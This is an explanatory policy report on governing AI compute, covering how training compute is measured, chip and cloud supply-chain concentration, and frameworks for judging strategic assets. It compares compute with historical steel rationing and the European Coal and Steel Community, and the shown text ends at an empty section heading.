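# Compute as a strategic resource: comparisons with steel, oil and nuclear materials, and whether regulation can keep pace with hardware growth

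## What compute is, how it is measured and why states try to govern it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and by extension the hardware that supplies it. Compute, data and algorithms are the three technical inputs to AI, and only compute is physical. Governments now pay for factories that make the hardware, restrict its export to rivals, and write laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

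The basic hardware is the AI chip, a data-centre processor that carries out very many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. For a leading model, developers connect thousands of chips with fast networking so that they work on a single job. Such a group is called a cluster, and the building that houses it, with its power supply and cooling, is a data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

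### Amounts and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measure an amount of computation, such as the total used to train a model, known as its training compute. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measure the speed of a chip or cluster. The two are easy to mix up, partly because chip makers write the speed as "FLOPS". Rules have used both measures. The American Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, for clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, a speed that takes roughly 100,000 H100s.

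To get from speed to amount, one multiplies by time and corrects for idleness. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the formula:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Take 16,384 H100s, the number that Meta used for its model Llama 3.1 405B, and run them for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The peak speed needs some care. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the common format for training, but with an asterisk. The figure assumes sparsity, a trick in which half of the values in each small block are zero and the chip skips them; without it, as a datasheet from Nvidia (2024) states, the speed is half as high. That leaves about 989 trillion, or close to 10^15. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. Utilisation is the share of the peak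 that a real training run achieves, since parts of each chip spend time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. So:

16,384 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 × 0.40 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is half of 10^26 and five times the 10^25 threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% in practice, which gives a range of 2.5 × 10^25 to 7.6 × 10^25, still between 10^25 and 10^26. At 40%, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach 10^26 in the same 90 days, and a single H100 would take about 800 years to reach 10^25.

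Training compute can also be estimated without knowing anything about the hardware. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments of the training text). For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. The imaginary cluster above would take about 68 days to perform the lower number of operations. Having two independent estimates helps a regulator, because a company that misstates one has to make the other agree.

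FLOPs can differ in precision, and an H100 performs about twice as many per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips sold. On this scale, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. By January 2026 the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That total is an estimate of chips delivered, based on financial reports and analysts' figures, and some of those chips may not have been running yet. The 32,500 chips that reach 10^26 FLOP in three months are about 0.2% of the total.

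### Training and inference

To train a model, a developer feeds it text or images, compares its predictions with the real data and adjusts its parameters slightly, repeating these steps for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model. Each question to a chatbot requires new computation.

The factor of six above combines two steps. Passing a token through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about four more. Inference needs only the first step, so a model's inference compute overtakes its training compute once it has handled about three times as many tokens in use as it saw in training, which a popular model does. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from before the chatbot boom, in which Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its machine-learning workload and Google put it at 60% for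 2019 to 2021.

Training a model and running it look quite different to a regulator. A large training run occupies thousands of linked chips for months. One copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen, and if someone publishes or steals the parameters, copies can run anywhere. This is the main reason Sastry and colleagues want rules on development as well as deployment. The distinction has since become less clear, because OpenAI's o1 and later "reasoning" models spend extra computation when answering. Erben and colleagues conclude that this has weakened the link between the compute used in initial training and a model's abilities.

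### From lithography machine to cloud

Turning raw silicon into a trained model takes six industries. Several of them contain a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that one state can cut off other states' supply.

The first is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They also report a dissenting view that chip makers could produce advanced chips by other means, though much less efficiently.

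ASML's machines go to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Here TSMC of Taiwan dominates, with 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026 according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which took the figure from the analysts TrendForce. For the third quarter a rival firm, Counterpoint Research, put TSMC at 75%, Samsung at about 6.4% and China's SMIC at about 5%, as reported by Lahiri (2026), in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* The denominator matters a good deal. IDC (2026), counting a wider market, expected a TSMC share of only 44% for the year. In the other direction, all these figures include simple chips for cars and appliances, and for the advanced processes that AI chips need TSMC's hold is tighter: Sastry and colleagues give it about 90% of foundry capacity at 10 nanometres and below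 in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest. ("Nanometres" here is a name for a generation of manufacturing technology; smaller means newer.)

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a premium form of working memory that sits in the same package as the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64%. China's CXMT has reached 10% of the overall working-memory market but does not appear in the high-bandwidth table.

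Chip design is becoming less concentrated. Nvidia held about 70% of the AI chip market in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all spending billions on their own chips. But TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, also makes the custom chips for the five largest cloud and internet companies. A buyer who leaves Nvidia usually still depends on TSMC, so competition among designers does little to diversify manufacturing, the most concentrated part of the supply chain.

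Server makers then combine the chips, typically eight H100s to a machine, with ordinary processors, networking equipment and power supplies. Nvidia sells some complete systems itself and leaves others to partner firms. Sastry and colleagues single out the steps before this one, chip design and fabrication, and the cloud services that follow it as concentrated.

Most AI developers rent their chips from a cloud provider. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Specialist providers are smaller but growing. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists CoreWeave at 2%, along with two AI developers that have become cloud providers, SpaceX/xAI at 3% and Anthropic at 2%.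 But only about a third of this market is AI work, so chip ownership is the better measure. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google held the most because of the chips it designs itself.

Every company named in this chain except SMIC and CXMT is based in the United States or in a place with close security ties to it, which gives the US government a position no other government has.

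### What makes compute governable

States have reason to care about compute because more of it has reliably produced more capable models. Researchers have fitted "scaling laws" showing that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute, data and model size increase. These laws predict average error much better than they predict particular skills, which can appear abruptly. Still, knowing who has the most compute gives a government a fair idea of who can build the most capable systems.

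Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute governable.

Large computing clusters are detectable because they occupy large buildings and draw power on an industrial scale. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. However, satellite images cannot show what the machines inside are computing, and most large data centres at the time held ordinary servers rather than AI chips.

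Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. A chip running one customer's work is also unavailable to the next.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. However, the listed speed is a maximum, and the speed achieved in practice can be much lower.

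The supply of compute is also concentrated, as the market shares show. Of the four properties, this one is the most open to change, because it depends on what competitors and rival states manage to build, and export restrictions give them a reason to try.

Many people can collect and copy data without being noticed, so its supply is neither concentrated nor easy to detect. Algorithms are not excludable, because anyone can use a method once it is published. In the 1970s, the American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties but rate neither data nor algorithms "high" on any. The ratings are their own judgement and are not based on a scale, but it is hard to dispute that compute is physical while data and algorithms are information.

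They see three uses for this control. Visibility means knowing who is building what, for example through an international registry of chips or by requiring cloud providers to report very large jobs. Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government might subsidise access for universities, steer capacity toward defensive research, or slow the whole field. Enforcement means using the hardware to make people comply with rules, for example by physically limiting how many chips can be networked together, or by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run can start.

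States had begun on all three before the paper appeared. Executive Order 14110 was meant to increase visibility. The American and European chip subsidies, about 50 billion dollars each, were meant to influence allocation, and the American export controls of October 2022 denied China the most advanced chips. Critics object that licences for large training runs could protect incumbents from competition, that reports to regulators would be a valuable target for spies, and that control over compute concentrates power in whoever exercises it. The paper largely accepts these as risks, and its authors disagree about which of the measures would be desirable at all.

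How much states can achieve by governing compute depends on which earlier strategic material it most resembles and whether officials can revise their rules as fast as the hardware changes. Governments rationed steel, embargoed and stockpiled oil, and put uranium under inspection. Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium. The choice of comparison matters because each material was controlled with different instruments, which failed in different ways. A barrel of oil does about the same work from one decade to the next, but the compute used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and 2023. A legal limit written as a fixed number of FLOP stays the same until legislators amend it.

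## What makes a resource strategic, and whether compute qualifies

Governments use the word "strategic" freely and seldom define it, although subsidies and trade protection tend to follow the label. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to pin it down. The two political scientists argue that an asset is strategic when private firms and individual branches of the armed forces will not look after it well enough by themselves, and when the resulting gain or loss falls unevenly on rival countries. They put this as a formula:

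strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport has more of it than high-end fashion.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so buyer and seller ignore it. For example, a company that pays for research into a basic technology captures only part of the benefit, so it does too little research. Without an externality, markets and procurement offices already manage a resource well enough, and it doesn't need attention from heads of government.

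Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality helps or harms one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership. A discovery in basic medicine soon helps everybody, so it scores low on nationalization even if it saves millions of lives.

Ding and Dafoe multiply the factors because they consider each one necessary. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry platoons, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so its externality is close to zero and so is the product. A new brewing technique might be very hard for latecomers to learn, but beer does not decide the balance of power. With a sum, a high score on two factors could hide a failure on the third. If each factor ran from 0 to 1, an asset with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would average a respectable 0.63, while its product would be only 0.08. Ding and Dafoe give no method for measuring the factors, so in practice the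 formula is a checklist. They sort their own examples like this:

| Source of the externality | Important, no externality | Important, but rivals share the externality | All three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, the 35-nation fusion project | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA technology since 1980 |
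| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits (chips) since 1980 |

### Three kinds of externality

Each row of the table is what Ding and Dafoe call a strategic logic. The cumulative logic applies where early success makes later success easier. Building aircraft engines, for example, takes expensive research and long experience, and China's manufacturers still lag behind the leaders despite state support. Private investors rarely put up enough money to break into such an industry.

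The infrastructure logic covers assets whose benefits spread through a whole economy or military. American railroads between 1850 and 1890 let workers move, factories serve larger markets and wholesalers ship food across the country, but the railroad companies could charge for only some of these benefits. The same problem arises between branches of a military. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s and shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off.

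The dependency logic concerns goods that an adversary could cut off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British blockade stopped the shipments, and Germany might have lost the war much earlier if its chemists had not learned to make synthetic nitrates. A manufacturer that buys from the usual supplier saves money, but the whole country bears the risk of a blockade.

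Ding and Dafoe attach dates to their examples because strategic status can lapse. Steel lost that status once the technology became standard. Some countries may have depended on others for uranium ore at first, but prospectors found it in many places. Oil and chips are their two examples of assets that fit all three logics.

### How American officials misjudged Japan

In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them in technology, and government departments, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe examined this episode for goods that officials had wrongly called strategic and for strategic goods that they had missed.

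Much of the trouble came from treating everything "high-tech" as strategic. A 1986 Commerce Department report claimed a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, and a string of councils and commissions followed. The department's statistics counted cash registers and scales as high-tech because they fell under "office and computing machines". When analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 became a $3.5 billion surplus.

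In the same year the government declared the entire machine tool industry strategic and negotiated a five-year limit on exports from Japan and other countries. But many machine tools were standard models that several countries could supply. The limit held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who had begun to reduce American dependence on Japan. Officials would have done better to focus on the few products, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports.

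Nobody was monitoring the supply of rayon in November 1988, when an American company called Avtex announced that it was closing. Avtex was the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, and approving a substitute would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last. Officials eventually negotiated a deal to keep the company open. The Pentagon also knew that software was important but did little about the 400 programming languages and variants in its weapons systems. The office in charge of introducing a common language never had a budget above $7 million.

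This evidence illustrates the theory better than it tests it, because Ding and Dafoe judge the officials' choices by their own framework. They accept that they cannot show that better choices would have made the United States richer or safer, and Japan's economic troubles removed the machine tool threat anyway. But they describe a real mistake. Most of the people who drew up the lists asked how useful a technology was, but not whether the government needed to do anything about it.

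### Scoring chips, data centres and cloud access

"Compute" could easily become another "machine tools", since the word covers chips, buildings full of chips and rented time on them.

Chips score high on all three factors. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, five American technology companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, and American AI companies still could not get enough chips. The externality comes mostly from manufacturing. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A cloud company that orders from TSMC considers price and delivery dates, but it would bear only a small part of the damage if a war or an earthquake shut down the factories in Taiwan.

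AI computing power is also very unevenly divided between countries, though estimates depend on which chips they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms use remotely, and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That would be about 16% of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million. The gap is wider for new production. David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, cited estimates that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year.

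A government that exploits this dependence may weaken its own position under the cumulative logic. Ding and Dafoe's example is chipmaking equipment, where American firms had about half of the world market. If the US government forbids a sale to China, a European or Japanese competitor may make the sale instead and spend the revenue on research.

Data centres have a clear externality of their own. On 20 October 2025 a fault at an Amazon data centre in Virginia caused more than 6.5 million website outages and disrupted banking, logistics and government, according to FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). But the chips are most of what a rival would want in an AI data centre. Huawei's site in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China but has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia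 Chips*. Electricity is the other main input, and in that China at least matches the United States, where the wait for a grid connection can last years.

A data centre gives compute a location, and a government can inspect, tax or seize equipment on its own territory. When the US government considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced chips a year, officials focused on where the capacity would be, who would run it and what obligations would come with it, according to CEPA's *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck*.

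Cloud access is the hardest of the three to score. A renter gets the same computation as an owner but can lose access suddenly, so renting creates a stronger dependency than having chips already in the country. Nationalization used to be low, because a Chinese lab could rent American chips in Malaysia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the US government might have left this route open on purpose, to see what Chinese companies were doing, keep customers for American providers and save some leverage for later.

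In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, restricted much of this remote access because it was a way around the limits on shipping chips (BIS 2026). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Ding and Dafoe had written that dependence on a supplier is usually political, so governments can use it against a rival. The nationalization score of cloud access rose because of the new rule, without any change in the technology.

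### The case that compute resembles oil and steel

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also considers compute strategic, but uses different criteria. Its *Compute is a Strategic Resource* (2025) describes compute as valuable, concentrated, controllable and scarce, as oil and steel capacity were.

The case that compute is valuable rests on how much AI companies spend on it and the results they get. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and for over a decade models trained with more compute have tended to do better on benchmarks. Some people object that talent and data matter just as much. High spending on compute doesn't rule this out, because an input can cost little and still be indispensable. An example from Stanford HAI supports the point about data. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with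 nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. However, training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on a great deal of text can still be expensive.

China offers something close to a natural experiment on whether talent can make up for a lack of compute. It matches or beats the United States in engineering talent but is short of chips. In the Hindustan Times report *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. The chip shortage may also drive talent away. An investor quoted in the report worries that China's best engineers will change jobs or leave the country.

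The objection that the value of AI lies in its use is harder to answer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that spreading AI through society now matters too, alongside building the best model. Kyle Chan, in testimony to the US House select committee on China, described Chinese policymakers as more focused on efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a Chinese education company told AFP that the restrictions had hardly affected firms that build AI into their products, since few of them train models. Ding and Dafoe would be sympathetic, since in 2021 they considered the infrastructure logic the most central one for AI and thought that dependency was getting too much attention. But widespread use takes chips too. In November 2026 DeepSeek limited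 the length of documents that its chatbot would read, to give more capacity to training.

AI supercomputing capacity is concentrated in the United States, which has about 75% of the world total, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by IAPS. Unlike oil, compute is manufactured, so a country without advanced chip factories can try to build them. The bank UBS expects domestic firms to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That would not necessarily end the chokepoint, because the domestic share also rises when imports stop, and it doesn't measure how many chips there will be or how good they are. At the Chinese memory maker CXMT, only a fifth of the output of one older generation of high-bandwidth memory is usable.

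As evidence that governments can control compute, IAPS says the United States is doing so, "albeit not perfectly", but the gaps are large. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that remote access provided nearly a quarter of China's compute before the new rule, and that smuggled chips provided another fifth. Eichengreen (2025) concludes that earlier US controls only briefly delayed France's hydrogen bomb. The United States refused to sell France its latest computers in the 1960s, but the French used slightly older ones and tested a bomb in August 1968.

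A delay may matter more in AI if good models help to build better ones. The current delay is fairly short, with Chinese models about six months behind American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the gap could be as much as nine months.

IAPS supports its claim that compute is scarce by noting that a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times as much as it did five years ago, after inflation. But each chip is also far more powerful. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that the hardware performance the same money buys doubles every two years, and world computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Compute is scarce only in the sense that buyers want more than suppliers can deliver.

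### Does scarcity help the side that suffers it?

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model comparable to GPT-4, for just $5.6 million. In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor argued that the controls deserved some of the credit because "scarcity fosters innovation." Engineers with unlimited chips have little reason to use them efficiently, but DeepSeek's engineers had to. He wrote that China will inevitably learn to make advanced chips, and will then have both the hardware and the better algorithms.

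Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND replied a week later. They pointed out that efficiency had been improving everywhere long before the controls, with the compute needed for a given result halving about every eight months for 12 years. Scarcity may encourage more efficient methods, but it also limits the experiments researchers use to find them. If scarcity helped overall, the poorest start-ups would lead the field, instead of companies with over $500 million in AI chips. DeepSeek was also a poor example of scarcity. It had acquired 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls and trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2022 rules and which matched the forbidden H100. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the chip embargo the company's main constraint.

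IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on AI chips and companies would sell theirs. China has since come close to imposing such a tariff. It has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which the US government had approved for sale, so that Chinese companies buy domestic chips. But its aim is to build up its chip industry, and no one in the Chinese government seems to think that a shortage of compute leads to better algorithms.

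These are separate claims, and the one about algorithms is weaker. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips can use them too. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, a published algorithm scores very low on nationalization. Events in 2026 also count against Villasenor. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July, and Tencent's president said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down.

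The claim about chips has stronger support. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei hardware, according to people familiar with the matter, and the head of a Chinese research firm told AFP that the new restrictions could be "an accelerator" for domestic chips. But China is still at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to the Hindustan Times report, so its labs would face the shortage for some time before they benefited.

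### Could overbuilding end the shortage?

Telecom companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre in the late 1990s. Engineers then found ways to send many more signals down each strand, and much of the fibre lay unused for years. Much of the computing capacity built for AI could also sit unused if companies keep building data centres and a breakthrough then lets most users manage with a tenth of the computation.

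According to CEPA, demand for AI computing power has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, well ahead of efficiency gains, while chip factories, advanced packaging, memory, power generation and grid connections all limit supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025. IAPS says efficiency gains have so far increased demand for compute, because developers use the savings to train larger models and serve more customers. None of this rules out a glut, since demand for fibre also grew rapidly right up to the telecoms crash. A compute glut would probably be shorter than the fibre glut, because chips go out of date in a few years and fibre lasts for decades.

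Even a long glut of chips would not settle whether compute is strategic, because scarcity is not part of Ding and Dafoe's formula. Idle chips in Virginia are no use to a lab in Hangzhou if the US government bars the lab from using them. A breakthrough that let a small cluster do the work of a large one would matter more, because a country that can manage with a few thousand older chips has much less to fear from being cut off.

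## Steel: how states rationed and pooled industrial capacity

For much of the industrial age, steel output was a rough guide to how large a war a country could fight. Ships, tanks, guns, railways and the machines that made them all needed steel.

Political scientists still use steel production as a measure of national power. The Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars, publishes a Composite Index of National Capability that averages a state's share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. The current edition, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. The United States in 1945 has the highest score, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the manual for a software package that includes the data. A country with 30% of the world's steel production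 and 6% of each other total would score 0.10, and half of that would come from steel.

The index counts a tonne of reinforcing bar the same as a tonne of armour plate, and it does not measure how a country uses either. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was making nearly twice as much steel as the United States, yet it broke up in 1991. Ranking countries by H100-equivalents can mislead in the same way, because the total does not measure how well the owners use their chips.

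### Why priority ratings failed

When the United States began to rearm in 1940, officials tried to steer production with priority ratings. They graded each military contract, starting at A-1, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders before lower-rated or civilian ones. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how this system broke down. An official who rated every contract A-1 could not be blamed for a delay, and contractors put the same rating on their own orders to suppliers. In November 1941 the government had to split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added others above them.

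A rating gave a manufacturer a place in the queue for metal, but there was not enough for everyone. According to the government's official history, reproduced in ibiblio's *Full Tide of War*, the armed services and other agencies had plans in January 1942 for about $60 billion of production that year, while the estimated maximum was about $40 billion. Factories exceeded the estimate by 10% but still fell far short of the plans. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the builders of escort vessels urgently needed it.

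The War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge, then tried to allot materials plant by plant. From October 1942 it required about 10,000 large contractors to report their needs and inventories, but it had too few staff to process the reports. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board that autumn, replaced this system with the Controlled Materials Plan. He announced it on 2 November, after closed meetings that included British advisers because Britain already rationed steel.

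### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Eberstadt expected that whoever controlled these metals would control the rest of war production too, because a factory without steel has little use for extra workers or paint. It worked like this:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships, told the Board how much of each metal it needed. There were seven claimants at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
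2. The Board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount of each metal for the quarter.
3. The agency cut its programme to fit and divided its metal among its main contractors. Each share came with an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket.
4. Contractors passed the numbers on to their subcontractors with their orders, and so on down the chain until an order reached a mill.
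5. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the Board. Cheating carried a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

Some manufacturers sold small quantities to many customers. Their goods were hard to trace to one agency, so the Board supplied their metal directly. The Board also had to decide what counted as a controlled material. Its January 1945 guide, reproduced by the digital library FRASER (1945), gives the example of a wooden desk. A desk held together with steel nails fell into this second group of goods because nails were a controlled material, but a desk held together with screws did not, because the screws were themselves a finished product in that group.

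Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the amounts for the last quarter of 1943:

| Metal | Requested | Estimated supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys (million pounds) | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
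| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27% more carbon steel than the mills could supply, partly because they expected the Board to cut their requests. The Board allotted them about 85% of what they asked for. That was still 9% more than the supply, apparently to keep the mills producing as much as possible.

### Did the plan win the production war?

The journalist Eliot Janeway credited the Controlled Materials Plan with nearly doubling munitions output, from about $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, and many historians agreed. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly figures and found that munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and output then fell because the government was ordering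 less.

The ration tickets also suggest that metal was no longer very scarce. In the third quarter of 1943, the agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they received, although some may have been hoarding the rest. In a regression, the plan's estimated effect is positive for most categories of munitions, but none of these effects can be distinguished from zero. The paper suggests that factories simply took time to build, and that generous contracts drew companies into war production.

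The timing is strong evidence against Janeway, but it does not show that rationing would have been useless in 1942, when metal was short. The plan was not yet running then, and the Board spent months finding and training staff. Cutting the programmes may have done more good, and it happened sooner. In November 1942 the Army reduced its supply programme for the year from $40 billion to $31 billion, about what factories delivered.

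Having enough steel also did not guarantee that factories could finish their products. The official history on ibiblio describes how a quarter's shipbuilding programme might have plenty of steel but too few valves or motors. The Board had to add separate controls in February 1943, and buyers of the scarcest parts then needed its permission to place an order. AI chips have a similar problem, since a processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory.

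### The European Coal and Steel Community

In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel industries under common rules. France and Germany's other neighbours feared that German dominance in these industries would hold back their own reconstruction or support another war, as Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, explain. The treaty created an executive called the High Authority and a Council of ministers from the member states. The treaty text, available from the European history archive CVCE (1997), gave the High Authority considerable powers:

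| Power of the High Authority | Consent it needed from the Council | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information from companies and check it | None | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day of violation |
| Bar outside funding for an investment that relied on illegal subsidies | None | The amount misspent |
| Set production quotas in a slump, or "manifest crisis" | Approval | The value of the excess production |
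| Allocate coal and steel in a shortage | A unanimous decision, but without one the Authority could act itself | Twice the value of goods not delivered or diverted |
| Set maximum or minimum prices | Consultation only | Twice the value of the illegal sales, and double that for a second offence |

The High Authority could also ban cartels and require companies to submit their investment plans in advance, and mergers needed its approval. It had its own income from a levy on coal and steel production, normally at most 1% of the product's value. The levy began on 1 January 1953 and was the first European tax, according to CVCE's *The economic and social role*.

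Alter and Steinberg call the European Coal and Steel Community "mainly a paper tiger". Companies had to publish their prices and stick to them, but in 1954 the High Authority admitted that most did not comply. When it decided to tolerate deviations of up to 2.5%, French and Italian steelmakers sued, and the Community's court declared the tolerance illegal. Governments also broke the rules. France controlled domestic steel prices and gave its steelmakers cheap loans, and Italy kept its exemptions after they should have ended.

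The ECSC's first big test came when cheap oil and American coal left European mines with coal they could not sell. The treaty had been drafted with scarcity rather than oversupply in mind. The High Authority wanted to declare a manifest crisis and set quotas, but the Council refused on 14 May 1959. According to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties*, France wanted different measures for different economies, Germany feared central control, and the other members disagreed about the quotas.

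In *The Ruhr's mining industry and its power struggle with the High Authority* (2019), Czierpka disputes that the High Authority was always weak, showing that it broke up the Ruhr mining companies' joint coal sales although the German government supported them. The treaty may explain part of the difference, because it let the High Authority act against cartels on its own but required the Council's approval for quotas. That difference in powers does not explain the High Authority's failure on prices, where it could fine companies and still could not stop the cheating.

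Quotas finally came in 1980, when the Council and the Commission, which had taken over from the High Authority, declared a manifest crisis in steel. Demand had fallen and most member states were subsidising their own steelmakers, as *The Applicability of the ECSC-Cartel Prohibition (Article 65) During a “Manifest Crisis”* recounts. Alter and Steinberg think the Community was useful in this period because it helped governments manage painful cuts they all faced. The treaty expired in 2002.

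### Public compute, subsidies and domestic priority today

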